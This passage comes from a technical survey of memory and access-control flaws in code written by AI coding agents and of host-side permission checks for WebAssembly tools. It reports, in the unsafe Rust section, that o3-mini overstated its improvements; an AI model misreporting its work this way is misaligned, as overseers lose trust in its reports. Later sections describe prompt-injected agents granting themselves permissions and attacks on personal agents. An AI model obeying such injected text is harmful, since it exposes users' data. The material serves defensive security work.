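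Chen and colleagues gave AI agents each project as it stood just before a human introduced a memory flaw, and a description of the change the human was making. The best of 15 combinations of model and agent framework, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent, wrote correct code for 46.7% of 105 tasks and code that was both correct and secure for 23.8%. Code that triggered new Semgrep warnings also counted as insecure, so false alarms lower the second figure somewhat. On tasks built around heap overflows, about 10% of attempts worked but contained the same flaw the human had introduced. The rate was 33% on tasks built around copying data without checking its size, though there were only about seven of those.

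These two studies used models from 2025. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer ones, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 150 real flaws in seven languages. Each flaw became three tasks, in which the agent wrote a function, a whole file or a large part of the project. On the memory safety tasks, the models wrote working code without the flaw 34.3% of the time on average, and individual models ranged from 29% to 42%. The researchers favoured flaws with complicated fixes in large projects, so the scores are lower than they would be on a typical plugin.

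Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) showed in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* that the surrounding code affects how often models write flawed code. They took 20 gaps in five C and C++ projects and made two versions of each project. The gap and its description were identical, but similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary safety checks in one version and lacked them in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol filled the gap without the known flaw 91% of the time beside safe code and 42% of the time beside unsafe code. All five models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did worse beside unsafe code, by an average of 35.4 percentage points.

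| Study | What the agent had to write | Result | Code without the known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 318 gaps in 27 projects | best agent | 53.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | 105 changes in 41 projects | best agent | 23.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | 72 memory-safety tasks | average of six models | 34.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | 20 gaps in five projects | GPT-5.6 Sol, safe code nearby | 91.0% |
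| Sun and colleagues | the same 20 gaps | GPT-5.6 Sol, unsafe code nearby | 42.0% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the first three require the code to pass functional tests as well, while Sun and colleagues required only that the project compile. Every task also involves code where a human had already made a mistake, so the failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary code. But each crash test checks for only one known flaw, and the agent may have added others.

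### Reminders, compilers and repair

Asking for secure code helps only partly. Wu and colleagues added a sentence to every task telling the model to make its code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. Across all kinds of flaw, the share of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, by about 16 percentage points for two other models, and by only one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even with the added sentence, the other three models secured only about half of the memory-safety tasks.

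In the study by Mahmud and colleagues, putting two correct programs written by humans in the prompt reduced the error rate from 16.8% to 12.9% on a sample of problems, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Agents can compile their code, read the error messages and try again, which improves correctness more than security. In SecRepoBench, agents passed the functional tests 18.3 percentage points more often than the same models working alone, and the security test 14.5 points more often. With GPT-5 in OpenHands, the gains were 25.5 and 4.7 points. The smaller security gains would be expected if agents fix the faults their tools report, since a compiler usually accepts code with a missing length check. Wu and colleagues also found that models that took more steps did not write safer code.

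A separate review looks more promising. When Sun and colleagues showed agents their own vulnerable code and asked them to look for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. That figure doesn't show how many false alarms the review would raise on good code. Wu and colleagues found that 44.0% of all tasks had a secure solution from at least one of their six models, while the best single model solved 25.1% securely, so a different model might catch some of what the first one missed.

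### Unsafe Rust

There is less evidence on Rust's `unsafe` blocks. *LLM4C2Rust* (2026) had models translate C programs into Rust and counted the unsafe lines with the compiler's help. With extra reference material, GPT-4-Turbo cut the number of unsafe lines from 114 to 1 in the file-splitting tool `split`. OpenAI's o3-mini often overstated its improvements, even when it added an instruction forbidding unsafe code. An unsafe line isn't necessarily an error, so these counts don't measure how often the code contains errors.

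*Unlocking a New Rust Programming Experience* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to remove undefined behaviour, which includes memory errors, from Rust programs. On a set of examples associated with Miri, a tool that detects such behaviour, its repairs passed 94.3% of the time. That is a good result for repairing known faults, but it doesn't measure how often a model introduces them.

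### From one plugin to many

A host may run dozens of model-written plugins. If each has probability *p* of containing a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* plugins is flawed is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Mahmud and colleagues report 2.39 heap overflows per 100 programs that compiled. That total includes programs for problems with no public tests, which the tools could never flag. Counting only programs that ran gives about 157 out of 3,967, so *p* is about 4%. For ten plugins, the chance of at least one heap overflow is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34%.

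Like the website bugs in the previous section, overflows aren't always exploitable, and none of these studies measured how often they are. The last column below uses a rate of one in ten purely for illustration.

| Plugins | At least one heap overflow (*p* = 0.04) | At least one exploitable overflow (*p* = 0.004) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 34% | 4% |
| 20 | 56% | 8% |
| 50 | 87% | 18% |
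| 100 | 98% | 33% |

The independence assumption is doubtful, because plugins from one model may repeat the same mistake or copy the same helper function. Sun and colleagues found such copying. In the extreme case, 100 plugins all depend on one copied function with a 4% chance of being flawed. The chance that at least one plugin is flawed is then 4%, instead of 98% under independence, but if the function is flawed, all 100 plugins are. The expected number of flawed plugins is four in both cases.

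The value of *p* is also uncertain because it comes from raw output, much of which didn't work. Among programs that passed all their tests, the rate for errors of any kind was 1.8%, which would give about a 17% chance that at least one of ten plugins has an error. The rate could easily be higher for a plugin that parses complicated files than for a contest program, and it could be lower for a plugin written by a frontier model.

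### What native results imply for WebAssembly

No published study appears to have measured how often model-written code contains memory errors when compiled to WebAssembly. *WADE* notes that C and C++ programs keep their memory bugs when compiled to WebAssembly, so the native rates are a reasonable first estimate for the same source code.

If a model forgets to compare a name's length with 16, the comparison is missing whichever processor the compiler targets, but crash rates can differ. The benchmarks detect errors because the test build stops, whereas an ordinary WebAssembly module often keeps running after the same overflow, as Stiévenart and colleagues found with the Juliet programs. A developer who tries out a model-written module may therefore see fewer signs of memory errors than the native figures suggest.

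Some code that is safe when compiled natively is unsafe in a WebAssembly module, because most modules use 32-bit sizes and modern computers use 64-bit ones. Suppose a program needs space for 268,435,456 records of 16 bytes each. In native 64-bit code the product is 4,294,967,296 bytes, but in a 32-bit module it wraps round to zero. The program could then request an empty buffer and write far beyond it. A benchmark that runs only native 64-bit code would miss this bug.

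The studies of native code also don't record what lies next to the faulty buffer, so they can't show how many errors would reach a role, a password or other data that a permission check relies on.

### Missing access checks

A model can also leave out the permission check. For example, if someone asks for a function that returns a note by its number, the model might write one that returns any note to any member. The function would pass an ordinary test. Because it corrupts no memory, neither the sandbox nor a memory-safe language would prevent the leak.

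Wu and colleagues found access-control mistakes harder for models to avoid than memory errors. On the access-control tasks, the six models produced working and secure code 18.3% of the time, about half their rate for memory safety. Individual models scored between 12% and 25%. The researchers explain that a careful programmer includes a length check without being asked because it belongs to the code being written, whereas who may read a note is a policy, which the task descriptions never mentioned. They did confirm, for every task, that a secure version could pass all the functional tests. In some failures, the model wrote a check but never called it.

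Existing code also influences these mistakes. Sun and colleagues had agents write 96 web services and tested them for seven kinds of flaw, including incorrect authorisation. Agents working beside insecure services wrote fully correct and secure ones 7.8 percentage points less often than agents working beside secure services. For one model, GLM 5.3, telling the agent to follow the existing style doubled the harm from neighbouring insecure services, compared with giving no instruction.

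The usual scanners are little help in finding missing access checks. Taint tracking can detect SQL injection, but a missing access check leaves no flow of data to follow. *ABSENTIA* (2026) tested CodeQL and Semgrep on 30 published access-control flaws in open-source applications, and neither found any. The paper's own tool infers what each part of an application should check from the rest of the application. It found 19 of the 30 flaws, and about half of its reports were correct.

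Naming the type of weakness in the prompt may not help much either. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this on SusVibes, a set of Python tasks covering many kinds of flaw. Security improved by about three points, while the share of working code fell by as much as seven.

A host-side check can stop the faulty notes function if the host knows who owns each note. But a model may also write the host's code, and it can omit the check there just as easily. The developer can at least put a rule such as "members may read only their own notes" in the specification, and test it by logging in as one member and requesting another's note.

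## Tool programs written by models, with permissions enforced by the host

When a host can't rely on the permission checks in a model's code, it can decide whether to allow each request the module makes. *Beyond Static Endpoints* presents ToolPro, which sends every outside action of a model-written program through one function that the host controls. Researchers at Peking University built ToolPro mainly to make agents faster, but a host could also use that function to check permissions.

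### From a model's program to a running module

An agent usually works with a web service one request at a time. It calls an *endpoint*, a named operation that the service offers, reads the response and asks the model what to do next. Changing the visibility of ten notes this way takes ten requests and about ten rounds of model output. With ToolPro, the model writes one program containing the whole loop, and the agent sends it to a server beside the service.

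The model writes the program in Rust, and the server rewrites it into a restricted form that allows conditions and loops but no threads, dynamic linking or unsafe memory operations. The server also turns all outside access into calls to a single function, `CALL`, and rejects a program that needs any other kind of access. The Rust compiler then produces a module, and Wasmtime runs it. If the program fails to compile or crashes, a model repairs it using the error messages. If it still fails after a fixed number of attempts, the agent goes back to calling endpoints one at a time.

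`CALL` is the module's only import. It takes the name or number of an endpoint, the arguments as JSON text, and a label, READ or WRITE. The host passes the request to the service and returns the answer.

The ban on unsafe operations should prevent most overflows in the model's own code, but a fault in a library could still cause one.

### Whether the host relies on the module's label

The labels exist so that the host can rerun a repaired program without repeating completed writes. Suppose a program records a payment and then crashes. After a model fixes the crash, the server runs the program again from the start, which could record the payment twice. To avoid this, the host keeps a log of completed writes. When the repaired program reaches a write with the same endpoint and arguments as one in the log, the host returns the saved answer instead of sending the request again. It always resends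 reads. If the repair has changed the arguments or order of completed writes, the host stops using the log and the agent goes back to making single calls.

The host therefore needs to know which calls are writes. In *Beyond Static Endpoints*, every endpoint has a declared label, and the host checks the label the module passes against it. The algorithm for replaying writes doesn't compare the two labels and uses only the label in the call, so it is safe only if the host has already compared them for that call. Comparing them once, while building the program, would not be enough, because an overflow can change the label the module passes later.

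The table shows how three possible hosts would treat the same calls.

| What the module passes | Host accepts the module's label | Host uses only its own label | Host compares the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| write endpoint, WRITE | sends and logs it | sends and logs it | sends and logs it |
| write endpoint, READ | sends it without logging, so a retry may repeat it | sends and logs it | refuses |
| read endpoint, WRITE | logs it, so a retry may return an old answer | sends it | refuses |

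An overflow could produce the middle row by changing the label. It could also replace the name of a read endpoint with that of a write endpoint, since a name stored as text is in linear memory. A host that uses only its own label would then carry out a write that the programmer never coded, while a host that compares the labels would detect the mismatch and refuse.

The module's label is therefore useful for comparison, much like a canary, as long as the host never acts on it alone. The comparison can't detect an overflow that swaps one write endpoint for another, and it doesn't restrain a hijacked model, which would write the matching label.

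ToolPro uses the labels only to make retries safe, so a wrong label would at worst cause a repeated write or stale data. A host could also use the labels for permissions, for example by letting trainees run only programs that read. If the host relied on the module's label, one altered value would let a trainee's program write.

### What the evaluation measured

The researchers tested ToolPro on three open-source applications: Memos for notes, Directus for database access, and MinIO for file storage. The client was in Beijing and the server usually in Sydney. The largest improvement was on a task that moved files in MinIO and created notes in Memos, where ToolPro cut the time from 52.7 to 24.5 seconds, reduced the client's traffic by 96.1%, and raised the success rate from 20% to 80%. On three other complicated tasks, the average time fell from 30.2 to 17.9 seconds and the success rate rose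 from 60% to 93%. The researchers generally averaged five runs, so 20% probably means one success in five.

ToolPro saves time because the agent makes fewer trips across the network and its model makes fewer decisions along the way. On the three complicated tasks, the time spent on the agent's model fell from 15.0 to 7.1 seconds, which was nearly two-thirds of the total saving. The system estimates the saving for a task with *N* calls as

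(*N* − 1) × (network round trip + model's decision time) − time to build the program

and writes a program only if the result is positive. In a test with eight calls and a round trip of two seconds, the program took 17.5 seconds, against 30.5 for ToolPro's own step-by-step mode. With a round trip of one millisecond, the program was about a second slower, because a model had to write it and a compiler had to build it. The measurements imply that the two modes would take equally long at a round trip of about 0.15 seconds.

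Success also depended on the model. On one of the complicated tasks, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded every time, while Qwen3 Coder Flash succeeded 80% of the time. With the log of writes switched off, the agent had to go back to single calls in 3 of 15 runs, compared with none when the log was on.

The experiments included no attacks, so they don't show how well the design resists a hostile or corrupted program. They do suggest that checks at the import add little time, since running the module, including handling its writes, took about 2.5 seconds of a total of roughly 18.

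### What a corrupted program can still do

Suppose the notes service from the first section accepts tool programs. The host lets one program use `list_notes`, `rename_user` and `delete_note`, and reserves `export_accounts` for the service's own staff. The program checks the user's role itself, and a library inside it contains the overflow that changed Bartholomew's role from `m` to `a`.

After the overflow, the program will delete notes for an ordinary member. An attacker with more control over its memory might also choose which notes it deletes and which users it renames, because the host has granted those calls. The program still can't export the accounts, because writing to linear memory doesn't change the host's list of permitted endpoints. A corrupted module can misuse any call the host has granted it, but no others, unless the runtime or host is also faulty.

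A list of permitted actions limits a module only if the host enforces it. When each action is a separate import, the host fixes the set as it loads the module, and a module without an `export_accounts` import cannot call it. With a single import such as `CALL`, the endpoint's name is an argument. An overflow in the module's memory can change `list_notes` to `export_accounts`, so the host has to check the name against its list on every call. A single import is easier to log and control, but separate imports leave the host's programmer fewer checks to forget.

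ToolPro's published design has no list of endpoints for each program and no rule about which user may do what. A host that adopted it for programs with different permissions would have to add both.

### A program that reads every customer

A list of permitted endpoints doesn't help if one of them returns data the user isn't allowed to see. For example, a company has 5,000 customers, and each salesperson may see only their own. A model writes a tool for salesperson 17 that calls `list_customers`, receives all 5,000 records, filters them to that salesperson's 40 customers and displays the result.

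The filter is correct, but it is a module-side check. The number 17 is stored in linear memory, perhaps next to a buffer for search text. If an overflow changes it to 18, the tool displays another salesperson's customers. The host receives one permitted call and one well-formed list, so checking the form of returned values would not reveal the mistake. A bug that only reads memory is just as bad, since all 5,000 records are in the module's memory and could leak. Even without a memory bug, the tool would display other salespeople's customers if the model omitted the filter.

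The host's programmer can prevent this by changing what the call returns.

| What the host offers | What a corrupted tool can obtain |
|---|---|
| `list_customers()`, which returns everyone | all 5,000 records at once |
| `list_customers(user)`, where the module supplies the user's number | all 5,000, one salesperson at a time |
| `list_customers()`, where the host takes the user from the session | the 40 records of salesperson 17 |
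| `read_customer(id)`, where the host checks who owns the record | the same 40 records, one at a time |

A module can pass any user's number to a call that takes one, so the call alone doesn't enforce per-user permissions. In one of ToolPro's test tasks, for example, the program reads the notes of users 1 to *N* and supplies each user's number itself. That is fine for measuring speed, but in a real service the host would have to check each number against the person who started the program.

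### Checks for each user and each object

As in the notes example, the host can identify the user from the session in every imported function. When a call names a record, the host looks up the record's owner and refuses the call if the session's user has no right to the record. An overflow can then change which of the user's own customers the tool displays, but it can't make the tool display anyone else's.

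Some plugin frameworks leave permission checks entirely to the application. Extism, a framework for adding WebAssembly plugins to existing programs, lets the application's developer write functions that plugins can import. An example in Extism's Go SDK stores a value under whatever key the plugin supplies. An application with several users would need to add the user's identity to each key, or one user's plugin could overwrite another's data.

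The host should also limit what its own requests can do. If it makes every request to the customer database through one powerful account, the database can't check the permissions of the salesperson the request serves, so the host's check is the only one. With a separate account for each salesperson, the database can refuse a request that the host wrongly lets through.

Rules can also limit the values in a tool's request. *Type-Checked Compliance* describes a gateway for financial agents that holds each proposed action and extracts its arguments. The gateway adds facts from the firm's own systems, such as the capital available that day, and uses the proof checker Lean to confirm that the action satisfies the rules. One example rule forbids trades above 10% of the day's available capital. If the firm has $50 million available, this rule would block a $6 million trade from a corrupted tool but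 allow an unwanted $4 million one.

The paper proposes this system but does not test it. Its timing figure of about five microseconds per check comes from Amazon's work on Cedar, a language for access rules. The design also has a model translate the firm's written policy into formal rules, and the proof checker will enforce any errors in that translation.

Docker's *MCP policy reference* describes rules in Cedar that a company can already use to govern requests made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Docker's gateway evaluates the rules outside the sandbox and blocks any request that they don't permit. The rules can refer to the action, the resource and the circumstances, but a condition about the requester's role never matches, so a rule such as "allow if the role is administrator" allows nobody. Docker takes the requester's identity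 from the scope that a company gives the whole policy.

Filtering in the host doesn't suit every task. Suppose salesperson 17 may see the company's average order value but not other people's customers. The calculation needs all 5,000 records, so filtering by user would give the wrong average. The host could instead ask the database for the average and pass the module only the result. This is less flexible, because somebody has to write host code for each new kind of summary, whereas a general `list_customers` call lets the model write its own calculations on the records.

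### Separate memories for separate components

A developer can also divide a tool so that the code most likely to contain a memory bug has the fewest permissions. WebAssembly *components* make this easier. A component is a package of one or more modules with a typed description of what it imports and exports. Components don't share linear memory, so they exchange copies of data through their declared functions.

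Suppose the sales tool loads contact lists that customers upload. Parsing uploaded files is risky, particularly in C, while updating records requires permission. One component, like the separate image decoder described earlier, could parse the file without any imports and return rows of names and telephone numbers. Another could receive the rows and call the host to update records.

The component that updates records still has to treat the rows as untrusted. If it updates whichever record matches the customer number in a row, a corrupted file reader can control which record the component changes. The host's ownership check would limit the damage to the user's own customers.

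Permission to call another tool can also undo the separation between tools. IronClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs tools as WebAssembly components, has an import that lets one tool call another. Under the interface file in version 0.4.0, each tool can call only the tools on its list, using aliases. If the file reader may call the tool that updates records, a bug in the file reader can trigger updates.

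An agent's model may also pass information between components. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four agents that run on a user's own computer, including IronClaw. In all four, the results of successive tools went into one shared text that the model read before choosing its next action. Separate linear memories stop one tool from overwriting another's data, but they don't stop a malicious sentence in one tool's output from influencing how the model uses the next.

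### A fresh instance for each call

When a host starts a module, it creates an *instance*, a running copy with its own linear memory. If the host uses the same instance for many users, corrupted data can remain in memory after the request that corrupted it, as with the replaced password in the earlier study. One user's data may also still be in memory when the next user's request begins.

IronClaw version 0.22.0 compiles each tool once and creates a fresh instance for each execution. Compiling is the slow part, so doing it only once avoids most of the delay. If the tool traps, the host discards the instance. IronClaw also limits each tool's processor time and memory, with a default memory limit of 10 megabytes.

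Extism lets the application decide whether to call the same plugin repeatedly, so a developer who wants to separate users has to create a new plugin for each user.

A fresh instance does not prevent corruption within a single call. If an overflow changes the role and the same call deletes a note, the note stays deleted after the host discards the instance. Files and database records also survive, so a tool that saves its user's role to a file and loads it at the next start could carry a corrupted role into the new instance.

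### Narrow grants

Granting a module fewer permissions leaves less for it to misuse if it is corrupted. An example in IronClaw's source code limits a tool's web access to addresses on `api.openai.com` whose path begins with `/v1/`. According to IronClaw's documentation, a grant can also restrict the request method, so a tool that only reads reports could be limited to requests that fetch data. Requests must use an encrypted connection by default, and an empty allowlist permits nothing.

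Like the agent language Turn, IronClaw keeps passwords and keys out of the module, and the host adds them to permitted requests. A tool can check whether a secret exists but can't read it, and the host searches each response for leaked secrets before passing it back. A corrupted tool can still make the host use a key in any request the allowlist permits, so the key should have few permissions.

Wassette, Microsoft's system for giving agents tools as WebAssembly components, lets a user allow a component to read an environment variable that holds a key. The component then has the key in its own memory, where a bug may expose it. Microsoft's *Managing Permissions* lists sharing keys as a normal use and recommends granting a component only what it needs.

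For web access, it likewise advises developers to name individual hosts and avoid patterns that cover a whole domain. The same page lists domains that developers often need, including `*.amazonaws.com` and `github.com`. Anyone can open an account and store data on those services, so permission to contact them may let a corrupted component send data to a stranger. A permitted address is safest when the intended recipient controls everything hosted there.

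### What IronClaw, Wassette and Extism grant by default

All three projects evaluate their access rules in host code, outside the module's memory, so an overflow in a plugin can't overwrite them. They differ in what a plugin can do by default.

| | Access with no rules set | Where the rules are | Finest web grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronClaw | write log messages and read the clock | list of capabilities for each tool | host, path and method |
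| Wassette | no files, web access or environment variables | policy file for each component | host |
| Extism | web requests to any host, but no files | a *manifest* supplied by the application | host |

According to Extism's *The Manifest*, an empty list of allowed hosts blocks all web access, but a missing list permits every host. The list is missing by default in the manifest's source code, so a developer has to supply one or call `disallow_all_hosts` to restrict access. A developer who assumes that WebAssembly plugins start with no access might never do so. For files, a missing list grants no access.

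Extism's design is otherwise sensible for this purpose. A plugin can read its configuration but can't edit it, as Extism explains. The framework passes data between host and plugin through memory that it manages separately from both, according to Extism's *Plug-in System*. As with Wassette's environment variables, though, the plugin can read any secret in the configuration, so a bug in the plugin can expose it.

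Wassette runs components in Wasmtime, which Microsoft chose partly for its attention to security (*Introducing Wassette*, 2025). Developers can also sign a component to show who published it and that nobody has altered it since, but a signed component can still contain an overflow.

A maintainer said in Bytecode Alliance's *git-wasmtime* (2025) that Wasmtime's command-line program could not restrict a module's web requests to chosen domains and probably wouldn't in the near future. Developers who wanted such a rule had to write their own host and add the check to the function that sends requests. IronClaw and Wassette are hosts of this kind.

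### Outside tests of IronClaw

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 kinds of attack on the four agents and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three tries. All 16 worked against OpenClaw, the popular assistant that IronClaw reimplements with more attention to security. Seven worked against IronClaw, five failed and four didn't apply.

The attacks used messages and malicious add-ons, and none depended on a memory bug in a module, but they show where host-side checks were missing. One user could read another's conversations on all four agents, and on IronClaw one user could also alter another's data. IronClaw had no rule separating one user's sessions from another's. Its developers describe it as a personal assistant, so they may not have expected several people to share one copy. Attacks on IronClaw's own code, system prompt and credentials failed, but those on its configuration and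 log files succeeded.

Pirch and colleagues also got IronClaw to fetch arbitrary web pages, even though its tools have a list of permitted addresses. IronClaw runs a tool in WebAssembly when the agent calls it directly, but not when the agent reaches it through an MCP server. An access rule at a module's imports can't restrict an action that doesn't go through those imports. The researchers recommend applying the same network rules to web browsing, messages, shell commands and every other outbound channel.

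Some of these results come from young projects and may already be out of date. The missing separation between users is harder to fix than a faulty filter, because the host has to record who owns each session, file and memory, and check that record on every access.

### When the agent writes its own permissions

A host can enforce its permission rules correctly even when the rules themselves are wrong. Wassette's documentation recommends granting permissions by asking the agent in ordinary language, for example to give a weather tool access to a folder. The agent then calls a built-in tool that changes the policy. *Permission System Design* (Mossaka, 2025) lists such tools for files, web hosts and environment variables, along with one that loads new components.

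This is convenient, and users don't have to learn the syntax of policy files. But a prompt injection that controls the agent could ask for more access in the same way. Although the sandbox stops the component from changing its own policy, the model that chose the component may be able to change it. IronClaw's *Building Tools* describes a similar arrangement in which the agent writes a tool in Rust, creates the file that lists the tool's permissions, and then builds and installs the tool. A model that has misunderstood the task or is following an attacker's instructions could write the wrong code and give it matching permissions.

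The host can require a person to approve each new permission through a screen that the agent doesn't control. Pirch and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests and tend to grant too much, as they do with phone apps. A request is easier to judge when it names a concrete effect, such as "send data to api.weather.com". A company could also set an upper limit in advance, so that the agent can grant access only within it.

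Wassette keeps each policy file beside the component it governs. Microsoft's example of an overly broad grant is write access to the entire file system. Such a grant could cover the policy files too, which would let the component change its own rules. A host should therefore refuse any grant that includes its policy folder.

When a Wassette component requests something outside its policy, it receives an error and the host can log the attempt. The log may reveal a corrupted tool that starts trying network addresses it has never needed. An overflow that changes a role in the module's memory leaves no such record.

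### Rules inside a Python interpreter

Many products run Python scripts through Pyodide, the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. The scripts may come from a model, a user or a third-party package. Some developers put their access rules in the same module as the script, for example as a list of Python libraries that the script may not load.

In *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*, Tokarev and Pearl (2026) found that these rules did not hold in any of the seven products they tested. The vendors responded in quite different ways.

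| Product | What it does | Change after the report |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | automates workflows | moved Python into separate runner processes |
| Grist | spreadsheet | moved the interpreter to Deno, a JavaScript runtime with its own permissions |
| smolagents | Hugging Face's framework for agents | removed the option to run code in WebAssembly |
| Terrarium | Cohere's tool for running model-written Python | closed the project without fixing this finding |
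| langchain-sandbox | runs Python for agents | closed the project |
| stlite | packages Python applications for browsers and desktops | no change to the code |
| cibuildwheel | builds and tests Python packages | no change to the code |

The maintainers of stlite and cibuildwheel consider whoever deploys the software responsible for isolation. Tokarev and Pearl accept that position for a library whose documentation clearly states the requirement. An agent framework may run code that nobody chose, whereas cibuildwheel users normally choose the packages they test.

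n8n and Grist moved the restrictions to a place the script doesn't control, which is the same remedy as a host-side check at an import. It leaves a separate question about how much the outer layer permits. Grist's new arrangement, for instance, protects documents only as far as the permissions it gives Deno are narrow.

Pyodide can still be useful if the developer doesn't rely on rules inside the interpreter for security. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* proposes sending model-written Python to the user's own browser to run. The browser keeps the code away from the user's files, and the application's server never executes it, so a malicious script can't reach other users' data on that server. NVIDIA's example draws charts, which needs no special permissions. The developer should still serve the chart page from a separate web origin, so that the browser's same-origin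 policy keeps the script out of the user's logged-in session in the main application.

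## Faults in the runtime itself: Wasmtime's security fixes of 2026

Host-side checks depend on the runtime to keep a module's writes inside linear memory. Hosts normally run modules inside their own process. If a runtime flaw let the notes module write elsewhere in that process, the module could change "member" to "administrator" in the host's table. It could also read any passwords and keys that the host had kept out of linear memory.

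In 2026 the developers of Wasmtime, the runtime that ToolPro and Wassette use, fixed several flaws that could allow this.

### The April search

On 9 April the Bytecode Alliance, the organisation behind Wasmtime, released fixes for 12 flaws, three times as many as in the whole of 2025. According to its *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), developers from Mozilla, Akamai, F5 and the University of California, San Diego used language models to find 11 of them in a three-week search. A user found the twelfth during ordinary use.

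The team had several AI agents read Wasmtime's code, mainly its compilers and the parts that contain unsafe Rust. The system then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw with a working example, which helps because unconfirmed warnings are often false. It found flaws more slowly after the first week and found nothing new in the third.

| Part of Wasmtime | Flaws found with language models | Most serious effect |
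|---|---|---|
| Winch compiler | 4 | a module reaches host memory (critical) |
| Cranelift compiler | 2 | a module reads and writes host memory (critical) |
| Conversion of text between components | 3 | a module crashes the host, or reaches host memory under some settings |
| Other runtime code | 2 | a module crashes the host |

Wasmtime uses the Cranelift compiler by default. A host can instead select Winch, a newer compiler that compiles faster but optimises less. The two critical flaws each scored 9.0 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale.

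The critical flaw in Winch let a module access memory before and after its own. Docker's *CVE-2026-34987* lists a working demonstration on ARM64, the type of processor in most phones and many cloud servers. On x86-64, the type in most PCs, the flaw may be only theoretical. The critical flaw in Cranelift affected only ARM64. Compiled code checked one address and then used a different one, so a module could pass the bounds check and still reach the host's data.

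Neither flaw worked with Wasmtime's default settings. Hosts that used Cranelift on x86-64, historically the most common choice in production, were safe from both.

Wasmtime is written in Rust, but Rust's rules could not have prevented a mistake like the one in the Cranelift compiler. Those rules govern how Cranelift handles its own memory, while the machine code it produces has only the safety checks that Cranelift puts into it.

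### Why formal verification missed a flaw

Cranelift translates a module by applying rules, each of which replaces an operation with machine instructions. Researchers had formally verified these rules by describing them in a mathematical model and using software to prove that each replacement gives the same result as the original operation for every possible input. Tests can't prove this because they cover only some inputs.

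The faulty rule first appeared in Wasmtime 32.0.0, but nobody had updated the verification model for that version, so the proof covered an older set of rules. When the team updated the model after the April search, the verification software flagged the same flaw the language models had found. The maintainers now plan to run the verification on every rule change.

The search also exposed gaps in testing. Wasmtime relies on Google's OSS-Fuzz for continuous fuzzing, but OSS-Fuzz has no ARM64 machines. The developers fuzzed ARM64 code only occasionally, and they don't know whether continuous fuzzing would have found the ARM64 flaws. Their fuzzing of text conversion checked that valid text arrived correctly but never tried invalid text.

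### Cranelift flaws in October and December

On 19 October the maintainers published advisories for two more flaws in Cranelift, both rated 9.9.

The compiler numbers each value in a function. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115889* (2026) describes a flaw in which a very large or specially made function could produce numbers too big for the space reserved for them, the same kind of mistake that turned record 4,294,967,303 into record 7 in the earlier example. The compiler would then use the wrong value, possibly one of a different type, and a module might be able to exploit this to escape the sandbox. The flaw affected every type of processor.

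According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115893* (2026), the other flaw affected only ARM64. Cranelift could give a jump the wrong destination, letting a hostile module run code outside the sandbox.

The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) notes that the maintainers had not reported any attacks. As of 26 October, neither flaw was in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

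Another Cranelift flaw, rated 9.8, became public on 4 December. OffSeq's *wasmtime · Cranelift* (2026) attributes it to jump distances that overflow at the extremes of their ranges. The table shows which versions each flaw affects.

| Wasmtime version | October flaw, all processors | October flaw, ARM64 | October fix | December fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 and earlier | affected | affected | none | none |
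| 36 | affected | affected | 36.0.19 | 36.0.24 |
| 37 to 42 | affected | affected | none | none |
| 43 to 47 | not affected | affected | none | none |
| 48 | not affected | affected | 48.0.7 | 48.0.11 |
| 49 | not affected | affected | 49.0.4 | none |
| 50 | not affected | not affected | not needed | 50.0.4 |
| 51 | not affected | not affected | not needed | 51.0.1 |

An ARM64 host that installed the April fixes was still vulnerable to both October flaws, or to only one if it ran version 43. A host that installed any of the October fixes needs to update again to fix the December flaw.

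The October flaws also show the limits of the April search. vuln.today's *Wasmtime*, a running list of published flaws, dates the ARM64 flaw to 2020, so it was in the code while the language models were searching. The models had stopped finding new flaws by the third week, but some remained. The other October flaw was still in version 36, which the project supports for two years, but not in version 43.0.0, the newest release at the time, so a search of the newest code would have missed it.

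The number of advisories is a poor measure of whether Wasmtime is getting worse, because some of these flaws are years old and developers now have better tools for finding them. However, attackers can use similar tools and don't have to publish what they find.

### A use-after-free in Wasmi

Wasmi is a smaller runtime that interprets modules instead of compiling them to machine code. It can't have code-generation bugs, but it still has to manage each module's linear memory. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66627* (2025), published in December, records a use-after-free in that part of Wasmi. A module could trigger it when its memory grew under certain conditions, which could corrupt memory, leak information or allow code execution. Versions 0.41.2, 0.47.1, 0.51.3 and 1.0.1 contain the fix.

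The old pointer in the password program described earlier belonged to the module, and the damage stayed in linear memory. The mistake in Wasmi was in the runtime, so it put the sandbox itself at risk.

### Altered data and new instructions

An attacker can use the October flaws only if a vulnerable copy of Wasmtime compiles a module that the attacker controls. An overflow in a non-malicious module isn't enough, because Wasmtime has already compiled the module and the module can't rewrite its own code. The overflow can change data, as Bartholomew's long name changed a role, but it can't add a function for Cranelift to mistranslate.

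There are two exceptions. A non-malicious module might already contain code that the compiler translates wrongly, and altered data could affect what that code does. A host might also offer an import that compiles and runs new code, and a corrupted module could misuse that import.

The distinction is less clear for the three text-conversion flaws fixed in April. Components may store text in different encodings, such as UTF-16, which uses two-byte units, or a more compact one. When text passes between components that use different encodings, the runtime converts it with code that runs outside both modules. Splitting a risky parser from the rest of a tool, as the previous section suggested, can therefore make a host depend on this code.

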